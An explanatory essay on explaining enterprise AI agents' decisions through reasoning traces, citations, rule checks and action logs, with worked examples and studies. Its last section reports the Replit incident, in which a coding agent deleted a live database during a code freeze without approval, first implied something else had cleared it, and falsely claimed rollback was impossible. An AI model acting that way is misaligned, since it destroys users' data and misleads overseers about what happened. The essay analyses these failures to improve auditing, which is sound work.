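# Reasoning traces, citations and rule checks as explanations of enterprise AI agents

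## What it means to explain an agent's output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works in steps, calling tools such as searches or databases before it answers or acts. Companies let agents answer customers, brief staff and make decisions, and when somebody objects to a decision, the company has to account for it. It can give reasons why the output was acceptable, or it can find out what caused the agent to produce it. People call both of these explanations, but a company can easily justify an output without knowing what caused it.

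*Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses the next step and the tool to use, and "workflow" for systems that follow a path set in code. Customer support is one of its main examples of agent work. The model can look up a customer's order history and the relevant help articles, and a program can then issue a refund. A company can also combine the two approaches, with code that always fetches the order and a model that decides what to do about it.

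This makes an agent harder to explain than, say, a spam filter, which takes in one message and returns one label. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where at each step s is the agent's internal state, a is its action (a tool call, for instance) and o is the result. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. If the agent looks up the wrong order at its second step, a refusal at the sixth may be sensible given the data it had and still be wrong.

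### Four tools and their records

Companies use four methods to account for the output of such a run. The most basic is workflow design, in which code fixes which steps run, in what order, and which decisions are left to the model. Alongside it is the action log, in which ordinary software records the tools called, the data read and the changes made.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Providers often show only a reasoning summary, a shortened version that a second model usually writes. Chaduvula and colleagues call traces "necessary but insufficient" because a model's generated account of its behaviour can differ from what caused that behaviour. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the logged action that followed it.

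A citation links a statement to a document, which a reader can open and compare with the statement. Rule-based validation uses code or a logic solver to test an output against explicit rules, and records which rules, if any, the output broke.

The model writes its own reasoning and, in many systems, picks its own citations, while separate software produces the log and the verdict. The model is therefore less able to introduce errors into them, but its answer can still be wrong. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) distinguish the integrity of a record from the truth of an answer. A log can be complete, signed and verifiable and still describe a mistake.

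### A refused refund

In an invented example, a shop's policy requires refunds up to day 30 after purchase, forbids them after day 45, and leaves the days between to the discretion of whoever handles the request. A customer asks for a refund on day 34. The shop's agent fetches the order, the policy and the customer's file, which includes past complaints, and refuses the refund.

The customer objects, so a manager pulls the records. The action log is complete and includes every lookup. The reasoning trace contains the phrase "outside 30 days", which is true. The citation leads to the correct clause, on refund periods. The shop has also written its policy as logic so that a program can test each decision against it. The program finds no broken rule, since the shop may refuse a refund on day 34.

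Everything is in order, but the shop is also allowed to grant a refund on day 34. If the agent had granted it, the request would still have been outside 30 days, the clause would still have been the right one, and the rule check would still have passed. Nothing in the four records explains why the agent refused the refund instead of granting it.

### Justification and cause

The manager has found a justification, meaning grounds that show an output is acceptable, whether or not those grounds produced it. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer AI researchers, uses the word in nearly the same way: a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. A causal explanation instead describes what made the system produce the output.

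The distinction is much older than AI. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* there is a government that taxes sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax exists, namely that it will reduce child obesity, and this may be why the government acted. But perhaps some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and the shares moved them. The obesity argument is exactly as good in either case. The entry quotes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, for whom there are not two sorts of reason here, only two questions that we use the one notion of a reason to answer. That seems the right way to take it for agents as well. "Outside 30 days" could turn out to be both the justification and the cause, and somebody has to ask the causal question separately to find out. (Nobody has to settle whether a language model has motives in order to ask what changed its output.)

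People can also confuse where the cause lies. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that "why did the system deny me credit" is a question about the system, while "why am I not credit-worthy" is about the applicant's finances. Similarly, telling a customer that shops have to limit late returns explains something about shops, but not what caused the agent's output.

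The kind of explanation needed depends on who is asking. The manager who has to defend the refusal mostly needs a justification. An auditor wants to know whether outsiders can reconstruct what the system did "without privileged vendor access", as Ozturk and Aydiner put it, and so needs good records first and causes second. An engineer who wants to change the agent's behavior needs the cause, because changing something that had no influence on the output won't help.

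The customer may first ask whether the shop was allowed to refuse, but usually then asks what would have made a difference. Often an employee has to answer. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of people who work alongside AI, describes staff who have to pass on an AI system's refusals to customers. They wanted to know which factors had shaped the refusal and what might change the outcome. One of them recalled that, without this information, there was little to say beyond sorry.

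Regulators ask for both. According to *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space (2026)*, which examines a system that blocks suspect payments, compliance officers and regulators need tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct any single decision. The *Tech futures* report on agentic AI from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they deploy and warns against connecting an agent to databases that its task does not need. A regulator might well ask, therefore, why an agent used the complaint history in a refund decision. Some customers also have a legal right to an explanation.

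*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) gives the most useful general standard, which is that an explanation should let an observer tell how much a particular input determined or influenced the output. For instance, it should help show why two similar-looking cases ended differently. The shop's four records fail this standard, although none contains a false statement.

### Plausible accounts and faithful ones

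The manager found the records satisfying partly because "outside 30 days" is short and true, and it matches the policy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the output. An account can have either quality without the other, and they suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

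Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this helpfulness as a further quality, utility, and a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows how it differs from faithfulness. A system highlights words to explain each of its answers, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

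Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any account short enough to read leaves something out. In the refund case, "outside 30 days" may well be part of why the agent refused. Faithfulness is also separate from soundness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when its steps are correct and consistent with one another, and notes that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. For example, if an agent miscounts the days, writes down the wrong count and refuses the refund because of it, the trace is faithful but the reasoning is wrong.

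### The counterfactual test

If reading an explanation can't settle whether it is correct, there has to be a test that could prove it wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any check of an explanation, because a check that cannot fail would support practically any story. The usual candidate is a counterfactual test, which involves changing one input, rerunning the system and seeing whether the output changes. This follows the idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second.

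In the hypothetical shop example, an engineer reruns the day-34 request 20 times with nothing changed, then 20 times with the complaint history removed.

| Customer's file | Refused | Refunded | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With complaint history | 17 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Without complaint history | 3 | 17 | 0.15 |

Removing the complaints cut the refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.15, a drop of 70 percentage points, so the complaint history had a large influence on the decision. None of the records named it as a cause. The log listed the customer's file among the things the agent read, but nothing marked it as more important than the other entries.

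The reasoning trace was partly faithful. Miller's survey stresses that people who ask "why" nearly always want to know why one outcome occurred *rather than another*. This customer was refused a refund that somebody on day 20 would have got because of the date, and the trace is right about that. But somebody else on day 34 with a clean file would probably have got a refund too, and the reason for that difference is the complaints. The customer was almost certainly asking about this second difference, which is harder to explain, and the trace explains only the first.

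The repeated runs are essential because the same agent can decide differently on the same inputs. Ozturk and Aydiner warn that even settings meant to make a model deterministic do not guarantee identical output. Suppose the true refusal rates are 0.85 with the complaint history and 0.15 without it, and the engineer runs the agent only once under each condition. The chance of seeing a refusal with the history and a refund without it is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Roughly one time in four (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255), both runs end the same way and the complaints appear to make no difference. A single pair of runs can also make an irrelevant input look like a cause. If an agent refuses half the time whatever the file contains, the two runs will disagree half the time.

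Twenty runs each way give a much better estimate. The standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20), or about 0.11, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.48 to 0.92 for the difference. We can conclude from this that the complaints mattered a lot, but the range is too wide to determine exactly how much.

If the measured rates are accurate, 85 of every 100 runs with the complaint history end in refusal, and at most 15 of those 85 would have ended in refusal without it. So at least 70 of the 85 refusals, or 82%, depended on the complaints. The refusal this customer received was very probably one of them, but no number of reruns can make that certain.

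The test can also mislead if the change is imprecise. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulability requires a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the factor under test, and uses a placebo to illustrate the danger. Patients who take a useless drug may recover faster because someone gave them a pill, so recovery changes with the treatment even though the drug did nothing. Deleting a complaint history likewise shortens the text the model reads and may make a long-standing customer look like a new one. A more careful engineer would swap in a history of similar length with no complaints, and would hold the model version, the instructions and the policy text fixed.

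An input may have caused an output even if removing it changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports decades of doubt about whether any simple "if this had not happened, that would not have happened" analysis is adequate, partly because of backup causes. In an example from Miller's survey, a woman unlocked a car with her key, but her husband's remote control would have unlocked it if she had not. Similarly, if the customer's file also held a warning about frequent returns that could produce a refusal by itself, removing the complaints might change nothing even though they had produced the original refusal. The engineer would have to remove the items separately and then together. Somebody also has to suspect an input before testing it, and the action log helps because it lists the candidates.

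The figure of 0.70 also doesn't show how the complaints led to the refusal. Nwadike and colleagues discuss the objection that a cause missing from the trace may still act through it. For example, the complaints may have led the model to write "outside 30 days" and stop, whereas with a clean file it would have gone on to consider its discretion. The trace would then be part of what caused the refusal, even though it doesn't mention the complaints. Testing this requires a different intervention, in which one edits the trace itself, lets the model continue from the edited version and sees whether the decision changes.

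The shop still has to decide whether past complaints should count when staff use their discretion. It may want them to, perhaps because it worries about people who abuse returns, or it may think that this amounts to punishing customers for complaining. The policy doesn't cover this.

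## An investment-briefing agent rebuilt around code, sources and checks

In the shop example, the agent had the customer's whole file and could use anything in it, so the engineer needed forty reruns to find out that the complaints mattered. A company can reduce this problem in advance by giving the model less material and fewer decisions. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, describe a system that does this with a fixed workflow, source links, rule checks and a detailed action log. They call the log an "audit trace", but ordinary software writes it and it contains none of the model's reasoning.

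The system writes short investment briefings about 25 listed companies in five Korean corporate groups. It started as a demonstration for a ten-week course on AI for business leaders, with most of its rules written as sentences in a prompt. Ahn and Kim then moved the rules into code, so the language model now does little besides write the briefings.

### One question about Samsung

Suppose a reader selects the Samsung group and asks for a summary of Samsung Electronics' finances that separates verified facts from points that still lack sufficient data. Code first identifies the company the question is about. This takes care because the same company appears under different names and identifiers in different databases, and the group also includes Samsung SDI (batteries) and Samsung Biologics. Every approved fact carries a company identifier, so code can leave out facts about the sister companies.

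Ahn and Kim had prepared those facts beforehand. They registered each document in a list that gives its issuer, its public location, the company it concerns, how the system may use it and a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Software extracted the text and proposed candidate statements. The system can use a candidate only after it is promoted to a "source-backed claim", a single statement tied to one company and one registered source. For example, one claim from Samsung Electronics' 2024 financial statement, obtained from the public data service for Korean company filings, is that 2024 revenue was 300.9 trillion won and operating income was 32.7 trillion won. There were 113 approved claims in total.

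The system also keeps wiki pages that summarise each company for background. Summaries tend to lose facts, so Ahn and Kim do not let the pages count as a source.

Next, code picks a few claims about the company and plans the answer. Each answer has to open with an interpretation, followed by supporting figures, risks, source links and follow-up questions. A language model, used here for the first time, receives the claims and the plan and writes the text. For instance, an answer can use the two Samsung figures to give an operating margin of 10.9% (32.7 divided by 300.9).

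Before the reader sees the draft, code checks it for internal identifiers that should stay hidden, source links that don't resolve, missing sections, and phrases that amount to investment advice, such as "buy", "sell" or a target price. If the draft fails or the model doesn't respond, a template fills in the same sections from the same claims without a language model.

Under Anthropic's definitions, this system is a workflow rather than an agent, because the model never chooses the next step.

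| Stage | What the log records | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Corporate group, company identifier, alternative names | The company's label |
| Collecting sources | Whether each filing, market, news, wiki and claim source was live, stored, a substitute or in error | Source links and how fresh they are |
| Selecting claims | Identifiers and types of the approved claims | Nothing |
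| Planning the answer | Sections, and filters on follow-up questions | The finished answer and follow-ups |
| Checking the output | Results of the leakage, link, language and speed checks | Nothing |

When a live model writes the text, the log also records the model's name, any errors in its draft and whether the system used the template instead. In the tests with live models, the log by default kept only a short preview of each draft, its length and a hash (another code for detecting changes). An auditor reviewing a rejected draft would therefore have the list of errors but not the full draft.

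### What the tests measured

Ahn and Kim wrote 30 test questions, six for each corporate group, and listed the claims each answer needed, which came to 109 references. All 109 led to an approved claim, and all 30 answers passed every check.

This result is weaker than it sounds and mostly shows that the system's parts work together. The template wrote the answers without a language model. The list of expected claims also determined which claims the code selected, so the test could not show whether the system would select the right ones for a question nobody had prepared.

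Ahn and Kim also tested whether the checks could fail, since checks that never fail would have produced the same perfect score. They made seven copies of one Samsung test case and put a single fault in each. For example, they removed an expected claim from one copy, swapped an unrelated company's identifier into another, and replaced a source link with the text "not-a-valid-url" in a third. The checks caught all seven faults, and each fault set off only the check designed for it. But these faults were fairly crude, and none changed a financial figure in the answer. The tests don't show whether the checks would catch more worrying mistakes, such as misstating Samsung's revenue as 390 trillion won or giving a working link to the wrong filing.

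The tests with live models are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, each answered the 30 questions three times, for 270 runs. In every run the log was complete, the source links and follow-up questions were in order, and the answer contained no internal identifiers or investment recommendations. Code produces the log, links and follow-up questions, so changing the model could hardly have made them worse.

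The models' own writing did worse. The system rejected 35 drafts and one call to a model failed, so the template wrote the answer in 36 runs. Of the 270 runs, 72 missed at least one requirement. GPT-4.1 mini met all of them in 86% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 69% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 66%. Because only 36 runs used the template, at least 36 of the 72 failures must have been in drafts the system accepted. Those answers lacked the reference to a selected claim or some other required content. The evaluation recorded these omissions, but the system did not replace the answers with the template's.

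### Prompt, filter or code

A well-instructed model might obey the rules without any of this machinery. To find out, Ahn and Kim kept Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and changed only how the system enforced its rules. They added ten hostile questions, two for each group. One of each pair asked whether to buy the stock and demanded a target price, while the other asked for the internal claim identifiers and processing records. With the 30 ordinary questions and three repeats, this gave 120 runs for each of three arrangements:

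- The prompt contained all the rules, and the model's answer went straight to the reader.
- A separate filter could pass the answer, redact it or refuse to show it, much as add-on moderation tools do.
- Code checked the answer and used the template if it failed.

| Enforcement | Rule violations that reached the reader | Ordinary runs refused (of 90) | Hostile runs blocked (of 30) | Useful answers, by the paper's count |
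|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| External filter | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 of 120 |
| Code and template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |

With the prompt alone, the model broke the rules in all 30 hostile runs and in none of the 90 ordinary ones. It gave no investment advice until somebody asked for it. (This also makes the clean record in the earlier 270 runs less impressive, since those questions were all ordinary ones and, at least with Claude Sonnet 4, there was probably little for the recommendation check to catch.)

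The figure of 88 useful answers seems to count every answer the reader received, since the filter withheld 4 answers to ordinary questions and 28 to hostile ones (120 − 4 − 28 = 88). By this measure the prompt-only version gets a perfect score, although 30 of its answers broke the rules. The measure also counts refusals of hostile questions against the filter, though many companies would be happy to refuse someone who demands internal records. On the ordinary questions, the filter withheld 4 of 90 answers, which Ahn and Kim's significance test does not distinguish from zero (p = 0.13).

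The main advantage of the code-based version may well be the template, which gives the system something safe to show when a draft fails. A filter that fell back on the same template might have done equally well. The zero violations are also less surprising if the same sort of check both blocks answers and counts violations, as the paper's diagram of the test suggests. A remark that the shares look "attractively priced" is arguably a recommendation, but a check for particular phrases could fail to block it and then fail to count it.

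Still, the experiment shows that putting the full set of rules in the prompt was not enough. Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one line to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on how the line was worded. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 72% when the line was a plain instruction but only 17% when it was a prohibition ("Never add or modify..."). A session counted as a failure if the agent missed even one function, and agents may well follow a rule about customers' money more reliably than a rule about comments. But a company can't rely on a rule whose effect depends this much on its phrasing.

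*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), by a researcher at IBM, uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for writing a rule into a prompt and hoping that the model obeys. The paper also separates strict rules from fuzzy ones. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but a ban on hateful speech needs a model to judge what is hateful, and the model will sometimes be wrong. A ban on target prices is close to the strict end, so Ahn and Kim chose a task that suits their method. A rule that briefings must not mislead investors would be far harder to enforce with code.

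### How much of the answer this explains

When code makes the decision, the action log is close to a causal explanation. Suppose somebody asks why the briefing used revenue figures for Samsung Electronics rather than Samsung SDI. Code matched the question to a company identifier and selected claims with that identifier. An engineer can change the company in the question and see the claims change. One run per company is enough because this code always gives the same result for the same question.

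The model's part of the work, at least, has a short list of possible causes: a few claims, a plan, some background pages and the prompt. If the shop had built its refund agent this way, someone would have had to decide whether to give the model the complaint history. If they had left it out, they would have known without any reruns that it could not have influenced the refusal.

The model also uses what it learned in training. Ahn and Kim's checks confirm that an answer has its claim references and links, but they don't compare every sentence with the claims, so a model could add a remark about demand for memory chips that no approved source supports. A correct link also doesn't prove that the model relied on the linked document, and researchers have to test that separately.

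Ahn and Kim acknowledge that they did not test whether the promoted claims are true. If a wrong revenue figure had been promoted, an answer using it would have passed every check, and an auditor tracing the figure would have arrived at the wrong claim. They also did not assess the briefings' quality as investment analysis.

The log also doesn't show why the model chose its words. Given a margin of 10.9%, the model could write that the margin has recovered or that it is still below its earlier level. The log would list the same claim identifiers for both sentences, but an investor might react very differently to each.

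Pehlke and Jansen's *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) gives an unusually clear example of the limits of this sort of explanation. Their system analyses how the factors in a business problem affect one another. A language model scores each factor's influence on every other factor from 0 to 3, and code adds up the scores. The code classifies a factor as "critical" if its totals for influencing others and for being influenced are both above average. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular pair a 3 and not a 2. Pehlke and Jansen state that they are not trying to make the model's internal computations transparent.

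A process that people can inspect may still be wrong quite often. Customs officers must assign each imported product a code that determines its duty. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed six-stage workflow for this task. The workflow extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about 40 possible headings, narrows them to ten and then to three using the official notes, and chooses a more detailed code, citing the notes that support it.

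One of their examples is a thin filament made of a polymer called PLA. A model that focuses on the material will choose the code for the polymer, but the rules classify a finished filament by its form. Because each stage leaves its own output, an officer can find where the workflow went wrong. On a benchmark of 632 products, the workflow's first choice matched the six-digit code 64.2% of the time. A manual audit by Zhang and colleagues suggests that some of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong. They also point out that a code can be right by accident, with a cited rule that doesn't support it.

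### When to let the model choose

Designers can make this choice separately for each operation. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes PayPal's workflow language, which distinguishes tools from functions. The model decides whether to call a tool, whereas the workflow always calls a function at a set point. The shop could make "fetch the order" a function, so that no refund decision happens without it, and "search the help articles" a tool.

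The usual advice is to use a fixed workflow when the steps are known in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with workflows and moving to agents only when a task needs open-ended decisions. This advice suits investment briefings because they all have much the same structure.

There is some evidence that the advice works. IBM has a product that turns plain-language requests into automation programs. At first, the model decided when to make a plan and then wrote each program in one step. Engineers changed this so that code always triggers planning early and the model then writes the program in three stages. Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, tested six models on both versions. The share of structurally valid programs rose from 31.5–82.8%, depending on the model, to 74.1–97.8%. However, the new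 version also gave the models more reference material, so the improvement can't be attributed to the fixed steps alone. A structurally valid program may also still do something the user didn't ask for.

More specific instructions can help even without fixed code. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), agents did the same 12 tasks first with brief, vague instructions and then with instructions that specified file paths and formats. They passed more checkpoints on most tasks with the specific instructions, but several tasks showed no change.

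Other results point the opposite way. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of getting a Claude Sonnet model through a set procedure with a customer. In one, an outside program built with a popular framework, LangGraph, kept track of the conversation and gave the model routing instructions at every turn. In the other, the model simply had the whole procedure in its prompt. The outside program did worse in all three of the subject areas tested, with failures in 9% to 24% of conversations against 0.5% to 11.5%. *AgentOrch* (2026) likewise found that models were more accurate when they chose each step as they went than when they wrote out a whole workflow beforehand, although the gap had narrowed in the latest generation. (Those were workflows written by models, which may be worse than an engineer's.)

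The strength of the model seems to matter too. According to *Compile, Then Page* (2026), companies usually paste their procedures into the prompt as text, and agents then skip checks or refuse requests they should grant. Turning the procedures into programs for the agent to follow helped strong models but made weaker ones worse.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate average performance from guarantees. An agent that follows its prompt may handle more conversations well than a clumsy workflow does, but it may also occasionally send money before checking the balance. Average performance probably matters most for a conversational support line. For payments, a company will usually accept some awkward conversations to be sure that the check always runs.

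A company can also settle the question over time. In a system for managing Microsoft's cloud networks, an agent investigates each new type of fault freely. If at least ten runs succeed and 90% of them follow the same sequence of actions, the system can turn that sequence into a partly fixed workflow. After at least 50 more successful runs and a human review, it can remove the model altogether. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) reports that after eight months about 45% of runs used no language model and the cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%. One of the fixed workflows broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system handed that step back to a language model, which could read the new format, and later made the step fixed again.

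### Salesforce moves decisions into code

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has made a similar change to Agentforce, its product for building agents. In the earlier version, the language model made every decision during the conversation, from interpreting the request to choosing the next action. Salesforce acknowledges in its guide for software architects that the same request could lead to different steps on different occasions, and that a company can't defend "the agent decided" as an answer in a compliance review.

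*Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives the example of telling a model to verify customers before it shares their order details. No prompt can guarantee that it will do so every time. Another Salesforce article says that agents follow such instructions 95% of the time and that a 5% failure rate would be unacceptable for order returns. The 95% looks like a round figure rather than a measurement. At that rate, a procedure with five such steps, each independent of the others, would run properly only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

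Salesforce addresses this with Agent Script, a language in general use since February 2026. The company's *Agent Script Language Characteristics* describes logic instructions, which run the same way every time and are meant for things like business rules. Prompt instructions in the same script go to the language model.

The architects' guide works through a bank transfer. The agent collects two account numbers and an amount, and code checks that the amount is valid and under the transfer limit, and that the account holds enough money. The model cannot call the transfer action until all of these checks pass, so no customer can talk it into making the transfer. If an account holds $500 and the customer asks to send $800, the code calculates the $300 shortfall and the model reports it to the customer. The shortfall is both the reason given for the refusal and its actual cause. It also shows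 the customer what would have allowed the transfer, which is probably their next question.

Independent reporting suggests that the company learned this partly from experience. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes one of them, Sanjna Parulekar: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backing away from LLMs. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the aim was more control. But he also gave a reason similar to Parulekar's, that models reason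 less consistently as processes get more complex.

Fixed logic also has drawbacks. The architects' guide warns that an agent with too much of it becomes expensive to maintain and can't handle the way people really talk, and recommends leaving open-ended customer support to the model. The logic can also fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Agent Script has a block for checks that run after the model has responded, but the platform skips that block if a designer lets an action's result go straight to the customer. The model also often still decides which part of the script a request belongs to, so if it misinterprets the request, the customer may get a consistent procedure for the wrong problem.

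The shop could put most of its refund policy into a script like this, with code that grants every request up to day 30 and refuses every request after day 45. Requests between those days are harder to script. The shop could add a rule that refuses anyone with more than two past complaints, which would let staff explain every refusal and let customers dispute the rule. But the rule would also refuse somebody whose three complaints were all about the same broken kettle. A model could take that into account, but if it still refused, the engineer would again have to rerun the request to find out why.

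## The Replit database deletion: action logs and the agent's own account

Asking an agent why it acted as it did is faster than rerunning a request many times. Jason Lemkin tried this in July 2025, after a coding agent deleted his company's live database. The agent gave a detailed confession that included a motive, and it also made a false statement that nearly led him to lose the data.

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app for it on Replit, where users describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs the code. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the app kept its test and live data in one database, not two as SaaStr had assumed, and the agent could change that database directly.

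Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. But the freeze existed only as text in his messages and an instruction file, so it was another example of what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

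### What the agent wrote about the deletion

Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes the agent's first message, in which it reported that the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin's last session. Lemkin then suggested, as a question, that the agent had wiped the whole database during the freeze without asking, and the agent agreed. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When he asked it to score the catastrophe out of 100, it answered 95.

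The agent also wrote that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, said this "should never be possible", and promised a postmortem to establish what had happened. The press reports rely on Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's posts rather than on a log of the session, so some of the agent's statements are much better supported than others.

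| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Something had cleared the data since the last session | Masad confirmed that the agent deleted it |
| It deleted the data without permission during a freeze | Masad confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin described the freeze |
| It ran the command `npm run db:push` | Only the agent's own message |
| A rollback was impossible | Lemkin's rollback worked |
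| It panicked | Only the agent's own message |

Fortune (2025) reports another problematic part of the agent's account, its claim that it panicked because its database queries came back empty. If they came back empty before it ran the command, either the queries were faulty or something had already emptied the database. In the second case, the command in the confession may not be the one that did the damage. Masad's post doesn't settle this because it confirms the deletion without naming a command, but a log with times and results would settle it.

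The claim about rollback was easier to check. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written on behalf of Replit's database supplier, Neon, had explained that each checkpoint saved the state of the database as well as the code. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide also listed database changes among the things a rollback would undo.

Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The lack of access is a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain why the agent confidently stated a falsehood instead of writing that it didn't know.

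The false statement also spread. Hackaday reported on 23 July that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost", several days after Lemkin had posted the opposite. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". Even SaaStr's account, which warns companies to verify what agents tell them, cites the agent's panic, in quotation marks, as the reason it ran destructive commands.

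An AI agent's confession is weaker evidence of fault than a person's, because people rarely invent their own guilt, while language models can be prompted to. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer told ChatGPT that it had once recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and it apologised for advice it had never given. Lemkin accused the agent in his question about the deletion and, as Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model*, also had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. An agent prompted this way might well have produced much the same text whether or not it was at fault. Users of other coding agents have since received similar confessions after similar deletions.

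Lemkin drew a sensible conclusion. He told Fortune that another time he would challenge the agent's account and find out for himself.

### What an action log records

To do that, he would need a record that the agent didn't write, such as an action log, which has one entry for each operation. The invented entry below is for a command like the one in the confession.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 16:04:09, lasting 2.8 seconds |
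| Agent | Coding agent, version 2.3 |
| Operation and tool | Execute tool: run_command |
| Arguments | `npm run db:push` |
| Result | Completed, 2 tables dropped |
| Permission used | Write access to the production database |
| Approval | None (freeze in force since 09:30) |

The result matters as much as the command, because `npm run` starts whatever script the project has stored under the given name, and a reviewer can't tell from the arguments alone what happened to the data.

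Companies increasingly take the names of such fields from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. The standard also has conventions for generative AI. In a sample from its documentation, a model calls a tool named get_weather with the argument "Paris" and receives the result "rainy, 57°F". An identifier links the call to its result.

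The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists additions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls and a field for reasoning tokens. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. An auditor comparing logs from different months should therefore check which version each log follows.

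The company has to fill in the last two rows of the sample entry. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* observes that the conventions identify the software that ran, which is what a developer needs. An auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. The Replit case shows why permission and approval need separate fields. The agent must have had technical permission to change the live database, since the deletion went through, but it did not have Lemkin's approval.

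With a log like this, a reviewer could establish which command emptied the database, when it ran, which version of the agent ran it, and whether anybody had approved it. The reviewer still wouldn't know why the agent chose that command. The agent may have been trying to repair tables that looked empty, it may have run the command as a routine step after changing some code, or the freeze may have had little influence on it after a hundred hours of conversation. Each of these would leave the same log entry. Some providers supply a reasoning summary that could also be stored, but it would be another account to check and wouldn't settle the question.

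Replit may have been unusually well placed to find out. According to Soto, opening an old checkpoint restores the code, the data and the agent's memory from that moment, in a copy where changes can't reach the live database. In principle, engineers could have opened the last checkpoint before the deletion and let the agent continue 20 times with the empty query results and 20 times with normal ones. If it ran the command far more often after the empty results, the panic story would at least have the right trigger. (They would have had to act within about a week, since Neon typically kept no more than seven days of history.)

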